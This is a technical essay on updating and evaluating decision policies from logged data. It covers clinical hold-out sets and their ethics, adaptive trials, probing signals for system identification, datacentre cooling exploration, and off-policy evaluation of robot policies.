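Suppose that women with certain test results have a 10% risk of a complication, and doctors give a preventive drug to anyone whose score is above 8%. The drug halves the risk, so 5% of these women have the complication. A model fitted to the new records would give women with the same results a score of 5%. This underestimates their risk without treatment, and the error grows as the original score helps prevent more complications. Doctors using the new score would stop treating these women, and their risk would go back up to 10%.

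Using only the women who had a score but no treatment doesn't solve this, because doctors may have had good reasons to think those women were at lower risk. Adjusting for treatment requires a record of what doctors did in response to the score, which is often incomplete.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a *hold-out set*, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates the predictive score. Doctors treat these patients without the score, and the hospital fits the next version of it to their outcomes. In controller terms, this randomizes between two policies, deciding with the score and deciding without it.

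A small hold-out set produces a poor score for everyone else, while a large one leaves many people without a score. If n of N patients are in the hold-out set, the total cost is

cost(n) = k₁n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost with a score fitted to n patients. The best n is the point at which holding out one more patient costs as much as the resulting improvement saves for everybody else. If k₂(n) = b + a/n, so that the error shrinks in proportion to the size of the set, setting the derivative to zero gives

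n = √(aN / (k₁ − b))

A population four times as large needs a hold-out set only twice as large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a set slightly too large rather than too small, because a score fitted to too few patients can be worse than no score.

The main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin reduces the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors use a score to decide who should take it. With 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, N is 400,000. The best hold-out set is 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% interval from about 8,100 to 12,400. The expected number of cases over five years is then 8,172. A second method, which assumes less about the shape of k₂, gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so the exact size of the hold-out set makes little difference to the number of cases.

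The paper uses two slightly different rates for women without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%. These imply roughly 15 to 30 more cases among the held-out women than if they had the new score, and roughly 600 to 1,200 more in the whole population if nobody had a score. But a hospital's real alternative is to keep using the old score, and the example doesn't estimate how many cases there would be with it. The example also uses synthetic data to model how the score improves with n. Finally, aspirin reduces risk to 63% of its untreated level in the text but to 37% in the formulas, and this discrepancy affects the value of the score.

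### Is it ethical to withhold a score?

The argument for a hold-out set is that every alternative gives everyone worse scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the loss from never refitting, or from refitting on spoiled data, grows in proportion to the population, while the loss with a well-designed hold-out set grows more slowly. They concede that the argument fails where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable.

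The case against hold-out sets is that a doctor owes each patient the best available care, and the held-out patients go without a score that would probably help them. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that the usual justification for a medical trial, equipoise (uncertainty about which option is better), doesn't apply. There is no equipoise about withholding a score that is known to help, and a hospital has no reason to use one that doesn't help.

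This objection is strongest for a new, accurate score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would withhold the score from some patients shortly before it is refitted, when it is least accurate. By then doctors may be unsure whether it still helps, and withholding it does less harm than withholding a new score would. The benefit still goes to later patients rather than to those held out.

Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so the new score might be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Chislett and colleagues think a random hold-out set without consent can be defensible if the outcome isn't an immediate danger and the patients aren't in a vulnerable state, but they warn that it could still damage trust in the health system. A hospital could instead hold out whole clinics, so that every patient in a clinic gets the same care,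 but standards would then differ between clinics, and the chosen clinics may not represent the population.

Chislett and colleagues contrast two risk scores, SPARRA and the Epic Sepsis Model. SPARRA estimates the risk that someone in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors can consider it alongside much else they know about the patient, so withholding it is unlikely to do immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. A missed alert could be fatal, and the patients may be too ill to consent. Chislett and colleagues consider a hold-out set unacceptable there, with or without consent, even though an inaccurate score would also do more harm. Holding out only patients near a treatment threshold, as in a tie-breaker design, would reduce the danger, but the new score would then lack data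 on untreated outcomes for the patients at highest risk.

### Randomizing treatment in intensive care

Hospitals randomize treatments for very sick patients when experts are uncertain which treatment is better. REMAP-CAP, an international trial, runs as part of routine work in many intensive care units. It enrols patients with severe pneumonia and can randomize several parts of their treatment at once, such as the antibiotic and whether to give steroids. As results come in, the trial can raise the probability of assigning treatments that are doing well, and it stops a comparison once the evidence passes a preset threshold.

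During the Covid-19 pandemic, the trial compared the arthritis drug tocilizumab, among other treatments, with ordinary care. About 28% of patients who received the drug died in hospital, compared with 36% of those who didn't. Doctors had been unsure whether it would help, so they could justify assigning it at random. Once the drug had passed the threshold, the trial stopped assigning patients to go without it.

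Here too, the benefit went to later patients. Equipoise doesn't remove this unfairness, but it means nobody knew in advance which group would do worse. Consent is also difficult, because many patients in intensive care are unconscious or confused. Depending on local law, a relative may agree for them, or doctors may ask the patient's permission afterwards.

When the probabilities change over time, analysts can also confuse the effect of a treatment with general improvements in care, much as they can confuse the effect of a new controller with that of the season. They therefore have to compare patients who had the same treatments available at about the same time.

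### From prompts to doses

A floor of 0.2 is reasonable for a toothbrushing prompt, since the usual harm is an unnecessary notification, but it would be reckless for vasopressors. Even with two doses to choose from, a patient with 13 decisions would have a nearly 95% chance of getting the less favoured dose at least once, and several such doses in a row could be much more dangerous than one. A limit on average reward might well permit this.

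Trella and colleagues note that when an action can have side effects, as a drug can, the patient's condition should restrict which actions the algorithm may choose. For example, the system could rule out any dose that doctors consider unsafe at the patient's current blood pressure. If two doses remain and doctors have no reason to prefer either, randomizing between them is much easier to defend.

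It may be better still to randomize once per patient, between two complete dosing plans that doctors consider equally acceptable. As with the planned cooling sequences, this keeps the weights small and lets doctors check for dangerous runs of doses beforehand. Doctors must also be able to depart from the plan in an emergency. Analysts should still count those patients under their assigned plan, because the reasons for departing can confound the comparison, the same problem that makes hospital records hard to use.

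This kind of trial has to be large. With mortality at 21%, detecting a reduction of two percentage points with 80% power takes about 13,000 patients if the two plans are equally likely to be chosen. If one plan has a probability of only 0.2, it takes about 20,000, which is more than the 19,275 patients in the whole sepsis data set. Oralytics, by contrast, collected 10,000 randomized decisions from 72 people in less than a year.

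## Practice in robotics and physical control

A controller for a robot arm, a boiler or a car usually gives the same command whenever its sensor readings are the same, partly because engineers can often prove that a fixed rule keeps the system stable. The commands are also usually continuous, so a fan can run at 52% or 52.3% of full speed, for example.

When commands are continuous, a logged command almost never equals the one another policy would have given. Situations don't repeat exactly either, as Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*. Importance weighting can still work if the logging policy is random and engineers know its *density*, the probability per unit of command. The weight is the target policy's density at the logged command divided by the logging policy's density.

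Suppose a logging policy draws a fan's speed from a bell curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The effective sample size is about 37% of the log for a target policy with the same spread centred on 52%, and under 2% for one centred on 54%. A deterministic target that always runs the fan at exactly 52% has no density. Engineers could count every speed between 51.5% and 52.5% as a match, which would keep 12% of the rows, but they would have to assume that rewards hardly change within that range. Over a series of decisions, the weights also multiply, so few usable rows remain.

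Engineers therefore usually fit a model of how the system responds to commands, which they call *system identification*, and use the model to predict how a new controller would perform. System identification has its own version of the overlap problem.

### A heater of unknown strength

Consider a heated tank in a chemical plant. Let x be how many degrees the tank is above its target temperature, and u the change in heater power from its usual level. One step later, the temperature is

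x′ = ax + bu + w

where a is the share of the deviation that remains, b is the effect of one unit of power, and w is random disturbance with standard deviation σ_w. The controller follows the feedback rule u = −Kx. With a *gain* K of 0.4, it cuts power by 0.4 units for each degree above target. Substituting the rule into the first equation gives

x′ = (a − bK)x + w

Engineers can estimate a − bK from the log, but not a and b separately, because u is always exactly −0.4 times x. If the estimate is 0.5, very different tanks would fit the log equally well:

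| a | b | a − bK with K = 0.4 | a − bK with K = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.1 |

In the second tank the heater has no effect. In the third, the reaction heats itself, and tripling the gain would make the temperature swing further from its target at every step. A longer log doesn't help distinguish these tanks.

The remedy is a *probing signal*, a small known disturbance that engineers add to the command. If the command is u = −Kx + d, where d is random with standard deviation σ, the temperature follows

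x′ = (a − bK)x + bd + w

Since the probing signal d is independent of x and w, regressing x′ on x and d estimates b with a standard error of about σ_w/(σ√N) after N steps. The signal adds b²σ² to the variance of the disturbance at each step, so the variance of the temperature rises by the fraction b²σ²/σ_w².

Suppose the first tank in the table is the real one, σ_w is 1 and the log has 10,000 steps. The temperature's variance is 1.33 with the current gain and would be 1.10 with a gain of 1.2. The last column shows the 95% range that engineers would typically predict for the new gain.

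| σ | Extra variance while probing | Standard error of b | Predicted variance with K = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Can't estimate b | No useful prediction |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 | 1.02 to 1.27 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.033 | 1.06 to 1.15 |

With 1% more variance during logging, the engineers can already tell that the higher gain would be stable and better than the current one.

### The same log with importance weights

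Importance weighting would fail on this log. At one degree above the setpoint, a policy with a gain of 1.2 gives a command 0.8 lower than the logging policy's. With σ at 0.1, that difference is eight standard deviations of the probing signal. Even if that policy has the same random noise, the squared weight for a single step averages about 6 × 10²⁷. A policy with a gain of 0.41 is close enough to evaluate, but over runs of 100 steps the effective sample size is only about a quarter of the number of runs.

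The fitted model does much better because it assumes that the response is linear, which lets it predict the effect of large changes in power from small probes. That assumption may be wrong. With a gain of 1.2, the controller would change the power about three times as much for the same deviation. If the heater reached its maximum power, the real tank would respond less than the model predicts, and the log might contain no sign of this. Importance weighting doesn't assume linearity, and its enormous weights at least show engineers that the target policy is far from the data.

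Unrecorded disturbances can also bias a model. If the reaction gives off extra heat for an hour and no sensor measures it, the controller cuts the power while the tank stays warm. Low power then coincides with high temperature in the log, and a simple regression could wrongly indicate that heating cools the tank. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, describe such correlations as a central problem of identification under feedback. The same confounding makes hospital records misleading. A random probing signal is independent of the extra heat, so engineers can estimate the effect of heating by comparing how the probe changed the temperature with how it changed the power.

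Switching off the controller during the experiment would remove the correlation, but this is often unsafe or too expensive. With the controller on, estimates are least precise at the frequencies where it suppresses disturbances most, because it suppresses the probing signal too. If it cancels 90% of a slow probing signal, only a tenth reaches the heater, and the variance of the estimate is about 100 times what it would be with the full signal.

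### Persistent excitation

The tank's model has only two unknown numbers, but real systems may respond to an input over many steps. A signal that is too regular doesn't separate the effects at different delays. If engineers add the same extra power at every step, they can estimate its total effect but not how much of it arrives after one minute and how much after two.

A signal is *persistently exciting* of order n if no fixed weighted sum of its last n values is always zero, unless all the weights are zero. A constant has order 1, since the difference between successive values is always zero. A sine wave has order 2, because any three successive values satisfy the same linear equation. Independent coin tosses between +0.1 and −0.1 are persistently exciting of every order, which is one reason engineers like random-looking signals that switch between two values.

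Sometimes the existing feedback is informative enough. If the tank's controller used the previous temperature reading instead of the current one, the command would no longer be a fixed multiple of the current temperature, so a regression could separate a and b. Without any probing, 10,000 steps would give b a standard error of about 0.023. But the delay would raise the temperature's variance from 1.33 to 2.03, so it wouldn't be worth adding just to get better data.

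In *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for models in which each output depends linearly on earlier outputs, commands and random shocks. If the controller is complex enough, or the delay long enough, relative to the system, engineers need no probing signal. Otherwise, a bounded signal that switches among separate values and has a high enough order of persistent excitation is sufficient.

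### The cheapest sufficient experiment

Engineers used to design probing signals by fixing the signal's power and making the model as accurate as possible. Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006) reverse this in *Least costly identification experiment for control*. They first decide how well the new controller has to perform, which determines how accurate the model must be. They then look for the experiment that reaches this accuracy at the lowest cost, measured as

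cost = α_y × (added variance of the output) + α_u × (added variance of the command)

where the engineers choose the weights α_y and α_u. The requirement is that the new controller must perform well enough on every system within the model's margin of error, such as a 95% confidence region. A more accurate model than that would only add cost.

A longer experiment or a more powerful signal reduces the margin of error, so engineers can use more of one and less of the other. In the tank example, a standard error of 0.05 for b requires Nσ² to be 400. The added variance is then 40% over 1,000 steps, 4% over 10,000 or 0.4% over 100,000. If disturbing production is the main concern, Bombois and colleagues make the experiment as long as possible and use the weakest signal that suffices. If time is the main concern, they use the strongest signal the equipment allows. If the existing controller is complex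 enough, they can leave out the signal and wait, which they call costless identification, but the wait may be impractically long.

Hägg and Wahlberg (2013), in *On Optimal Input Design for Feed-forward Control*, find that a stronger input signal can't always make up for a shorter experiment. They study a controller that measures a disturbance, such as the outdoor temperature, and corrects for it before it affects the output. In their simplest example, the required signal power is inversely proportional to the length of the experiment, but below a certain length no signal is strong enough. This is because the engineers also have to learn the effect of the disturbance, which they can't make vary more.

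In that example, the signal that needs the least power partly counteracts the measured disturbance. A signal unrelated to the disturbance needs twice as much power as this one if the experiment is twice the minimum length, but only 11% more if it is ten times the minimum. Simple random noise is therefore nearly as good for a long log.

The best signal depends on the system that engineers are trying to identify, so all these designs need an initial estimate of that system. If the estimate is poor, the experiment may disturb production more than planned or yield a model that isn't accurate enough.

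### Probing within output limits

Hu and colleagues avoid fixing the signal in advance. Their method leaves the existing controller in place and chooses each probe with the latest model, while trying to keep the resulting change in the output within limits. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates the model with the latest reading.
2. It predicts how far earlier probes will still move the output, and works out which new probes would keep the total within the limits.
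3. It takes either the largest or the smallest of those probes, whichever should reduce the model's uncertainty more.

The third step considers only the two ends of the allowed range because the information gained is a U-shaped function of the probe, so its maximum is always at an end. In the first simulated system, one unit of probe moves the next output by 0.57, and probes can't exceed 0.3 in either direction. If the limit on the output is 0.12 and earlier probes will already raise it by 0.05, the new probe can be anything from −0.298 to 0.123, and the method picks one of those two values. If no probe would keep the output within the limits, the method adds none until the effects of earlier probes have faded.

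Hu and colleagues prove that the signal is persistently exciting of every order if the chance of selecting each end never falls below some positive minimum. They also show that a permitted probe always exists if the output limits are wide enough compared with the largest probe. In their second system, with probes of up to 0.05, limits above about 0.26 are wide enough. The guarantee that a permitted probe exists assumes that the model is correct, which it isn't at the start.

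Their simulations compare the method with a standard two-valued random signal and with no probing, with 100 runs for each setting. The controller's target output was 1. In the first system, the random signal often moved the output by more than 0.25. The new method produced similarly accurate models with much smaller disturbances. It exceeded the limits during the first samples, before the model was accurate, and these breaches were larger when the limit was 0.12 than when it was 0.2. Without probing, the model improved very slowly, if at all.

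One version of the second system had an extra delay, which made identification possible without probing. Even in that version, allowing the output to move by 0.02 made the model improve much faster.

The early breaches are a serious weakness where a limit protects people or equipment, because they happen when engineers know least about the system. Engineers could start with very small probes and increase them as the model improves. The log is also unsuitable for importance weighting, because the earlier data and the latest reading fully determine each probe.

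According to the survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), researchers have studied the design of such experiments extensively for classical models but much less for learned ones. One open problem it lists is how to balance the information gained from data collection against the performance lost during it.

### Three hours of exploration in a Google datacentre

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested random exploration on a working server floor at Google. Dozens of units cooled the air, each with a fan, a water valve and an existing controller that regulated the temperature of the air leaving the unit. The researchers wanted a single controller to set all the fans and valves together.

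For three hours, they let every fan and valve follow a random walk:

new setting = old setting + a random step between −Δ and Δ, cut off at a minimum and a maximum

They took the minimum and maximum for each setting from past operation and limited the size of each step because sudden changes can wear out the hardware. With a step every 30 seconds, three hours gives only 360 steps. A random walk suits slow systems such as server racks because a setting can drift far enough, and stay there long enough, for the temperature to respond. Away from the minimum and maximum, a setting typically moves about 2.6 times the largest single step in ten minutes.

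The researchers used the data to fit a linear model that predicted temperatures and air pressures from the previous five time steps. Because they had so little data, they assumed that each location depends only on nearby units, and that similar locations respond in the same way. The new controller used the model to plan ahead, applied only the first step of its plan, and planned again 30 seconds later.

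They compared this with two models fitted to other data. One used a week of logs from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data. The other used three hours of logs from a controller that always took the action that looked best so far, with no deliberate exploration. A controller based on each model ran for about a day. The table gives the average cost of fan power and water on the paper's own scale.

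| Data behind the model | Cost, all conditions | Cost when temperature and pressure were close to target |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 115.9 | 110.2 |
| A week of ordinary logs | 116.6 | 117.9 |
| Three hours without exploration | 139.9 | 140.4 |

The ordinary logs had the same defect as the tank's logs. The existing controllers kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water, so a model could learn that difference instead of the effect of the fans and valves. Temperatures also varied so little that a model could do well by predicting no change.

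The evidence that exploration helps is weaker when the comparison is with the week of logs rather than the other three-hour data set. Over all conditions, the costs differed by less than 1%. The 7% difference appears only in the last column, which leaves out 14% of the data for the first controller and 23% for the second. Leaving out these data makes the comparison fairer, because a controller can save money by letting temperatures drift. The model trained on exploratory data was also cheapest in all four combinations of high or low server load and water temperature. But each controller ran for only one day, and conditions differed between days.

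The new controller cost less than the existing ones when both regulated the same temperatures (116.7 compared with 142.2), but more when the water was cold and the load was low. Lazic and colleagues estimate that their approach could save about 9% of the cost of cooling the server floor. They don't report the cost of the three hours of exploration, but even if cooling had cost twice as much during those hours, a 9% saving would recover the extra cost in less than a day and a half.

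The random walk has a known density, so the researchers could in principle have computed importance weights. But 40 units would have 80 settings at each step. Even if a target policy's setting counted as a match whenever it was in the same half of the step's range as the logged one, all 80 would match only about once in 10²⁴ steps. The fitted model was therefore the only practical way to use such a short experiment.

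The limits applied to fans and valves, so they constrained temperatures only indirectly. A random walk can keep a setting near its minimum for a long time, so every setting in the permitted range has to be safe when held there, even when nearby units are also at low settings. The model also gives little information about settings outside that range.

### Ranking grasping policies

Robots that learn from camera images are harder to model. A linear equation is sufficient for air temperature, but a model of such a robot may have to predict how a pile of objects will look after a gripper pushes into it. The logs also usually lack propensities, because robot data often come from a mixture of people operating the robot remotely, scripted controllers and earlier policies.

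In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) try to rank policies rather than estimate their success rates. The tasks either succeed or fail at the end, such as picking an object out of a bin. Each policy uses a scoring function to predict how likely an action is to lead to success, and takes the action with the highest score.

If an attempt succeeded, none of its actions can have made success impossible. If it failed, one action may have ruined it while the rest were fine, so the actions in failed attempts have no clear label. The researchers therefore compare

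average score of actions in successful attempts − average score of all actions

A policy whose scores average 0.8 on successful attempts and 0.5 overall gets 0.3, the difference between the two. A policy that gives high scores to nearly everything, averaging 0.9 on successful attempts and 0.85 overall, gets 0.05. The method needs no propensities and no model of the images.

The new method was tested on 15 grasping policies whose success rates on a real robot ranged from 17% to 91%. It scored the policies using 4,000 logged attempts by real robots, 40% of them successful, and the resulting ranking was compared with 714 real attempts. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Two of the other measures tested had correlations of about 0.5. One of these had done at least as well as the new method in simulation, so simulation was a poor guide to which measure would work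 on real robots.

Such a wide range of success rates makes policies easier to rank. A team choosing between policies that succeed 88% and 90% of the time would need a much more precise measure. The score isn't a success rate, so the team can't use it alone to decide whether a policy is good enough to deploy.

Irpan and colleagues assume that the new policy's mistakes in the logged situations are a good guide to its mistakes in the situations it would reach, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. They consider it reasonable if the data are broad, for example if a sufficiently random policy collected them. Some randomness in data collection is therefore still useful, even though the method never uses the probabilities of the logged actions. In their simulated grasping tests, the policy that collected the training data took random actions 10% of the time.

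### Estimating success rates without propensities

Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) estimate the value itself in *RoboFQE*. Their method is a fitted value model for camera images. It works in three stages:

1. A vision-language model looks at the last image of each logged attempt and judges whether the task succeeded.
2. A neural network learns to predict the value of each logged action if the target policy takes over afterwards, with that judgement as the final reward.
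3. The average prediction for the target's first action is the estimate.

The target policy has to compute its actions for the logged images, but no robot carries them out.

The main alternative is a *video world model*, which generates images of what would happen if the robot followed the target policy. Small errors in each generated image affect the next, so they accumulate over long tasks. Deng and colleagues compared RoboFQE with three such models on four sets of ten simulated tasks, with 750 logged attempts per set.

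| Task set | Maximum steps | Error, RoboFQE | Error, best video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Object | 280 | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| Goal | 300 | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| Long | 520 | 5.6% | 54.4% |

These are errors in a discounted value, which counts a success 1% less for each step the robot takes to reach it. On the longest tasks, the policy succeeded 43% of the time but its discounted value was 0.029, because a typical success counted for about 7% of an immediate one. The 54.4% error may partly reflect wrong predictions of how long the robot takes to succeed.

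A test without discounting used chains of five tasks. The policy completed the first task in 96% of chains and all five in 76%. RoboFQE estimated 95% and 54%, while the video models gave at most 98% and 0%. RoboFQE's estimates were less accurate for later tasks because the log contained few situations that a robot reaches after completing several tasks. This is the overlap problem again, and the neural network's output does not indicate it.

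On a real robot arm that stacked blocks, the log had 150 human demonstrations and 100 attempts by a separate policy. Three target policies had success rates of 33%, 58.5% and 81%. RoboFQE's average relative error was 7.5% and the best video model's was 10.3%, but the margins of error were wide enough that this difference could be chance. RoboFQE ranked the policies more reliably, with a correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.68 for the best video model on that measure. It did so even though its automatic judge labelled only 83% of attempts correctly.

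Deng and colleagues note that the method's accuracy depends on whether the log covers what the target policy would do, and that how to measure this coverage from images is an open question. They also have not shown that the method can rank policies on tasks missing from the log. A company could improve coverage by adding small random variations to the robot's movements when it collects data, but if these make a movement imprecise early in a long task, the rest of the task might fail.

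Video models can also bias comparisons between new and old policies. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model ranked policies correctly but tended to underestimate the value of actions like those in its training data and overestimate the value of unfamiliar ones. A new policy that takes unusual actions could therefore look better than it is. The model reproduced the robot's arm movements well but had difficulty predicting how objects respond to them.

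### Shadow running

No operator of a robot fleet or self-driving vehicles appears to have published an account of randomizing its deployed controllers to evaluate later policies. The closest example is Google's three-hour experiment with randomized data-center cooling, but Google ran it to fit a model for a new controller. Reluctance to randomize makes sense for vehicles, because an accident can be fatal and a log of random braking that caused no harm would be weak evidence of safety.

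An alternative is *shadow running*, in which the new policy receives live sensor readings and computes commands while the old policy stays in control. This adds no physical risk and lets engineers see how often the two policies disagree, examine the most worrying disagreements by hand, and check whether the new software crashes or responds too slowly.

Shadow running doesn't show what the new commands would have led to. In effect, it provides the Manski bounds for a deterministic log, which become wide when decisions follow one another. Suppose the commands differ by more than a small tolerance in 1% of decisions, independently. A trip with 100 decisions then has a 63% chance of at least one such difference. After the first difference, the new policy is responding to a situation the old policy created. If the new policy had braked earlier, for example, the vehicle would have been further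 from the car ahead, and later commands might have been different too.

Engineers can simulate what happens after the first disagreement, so that the new policy has to deal with the results of its own commands. They can also repeat dangerous situations in simulation as often as they like. But the simulated drivers and pedestrians may react unrealistically to commands the old policy never gave. A sensible order is to use shadow running to find the disagreements, then simulation to reject policies that handle them badly, and then closely supervised trials to test the remaining policies.

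Randomization is much easier to justify where a mistake wastes only a few seconds. Suppose a warehouse robot's software lists several safe ways to grasp each item and normally picks the one with the highest predicted success. It could pick the second-best 10% of the time and record the probability of each choice. If first choices succeed 90% of the time and second choices 87%, 10,000 attempts would include about 1,000 trials of second choices and about 30 extra failures. Because each grasp is a single choice from a short list, importance weighting works without a density or a long product of weights. The log overlaps with a new policy that reverses the top two choices, but not with one that uses grasps further down the list or grasps the software never proposed.
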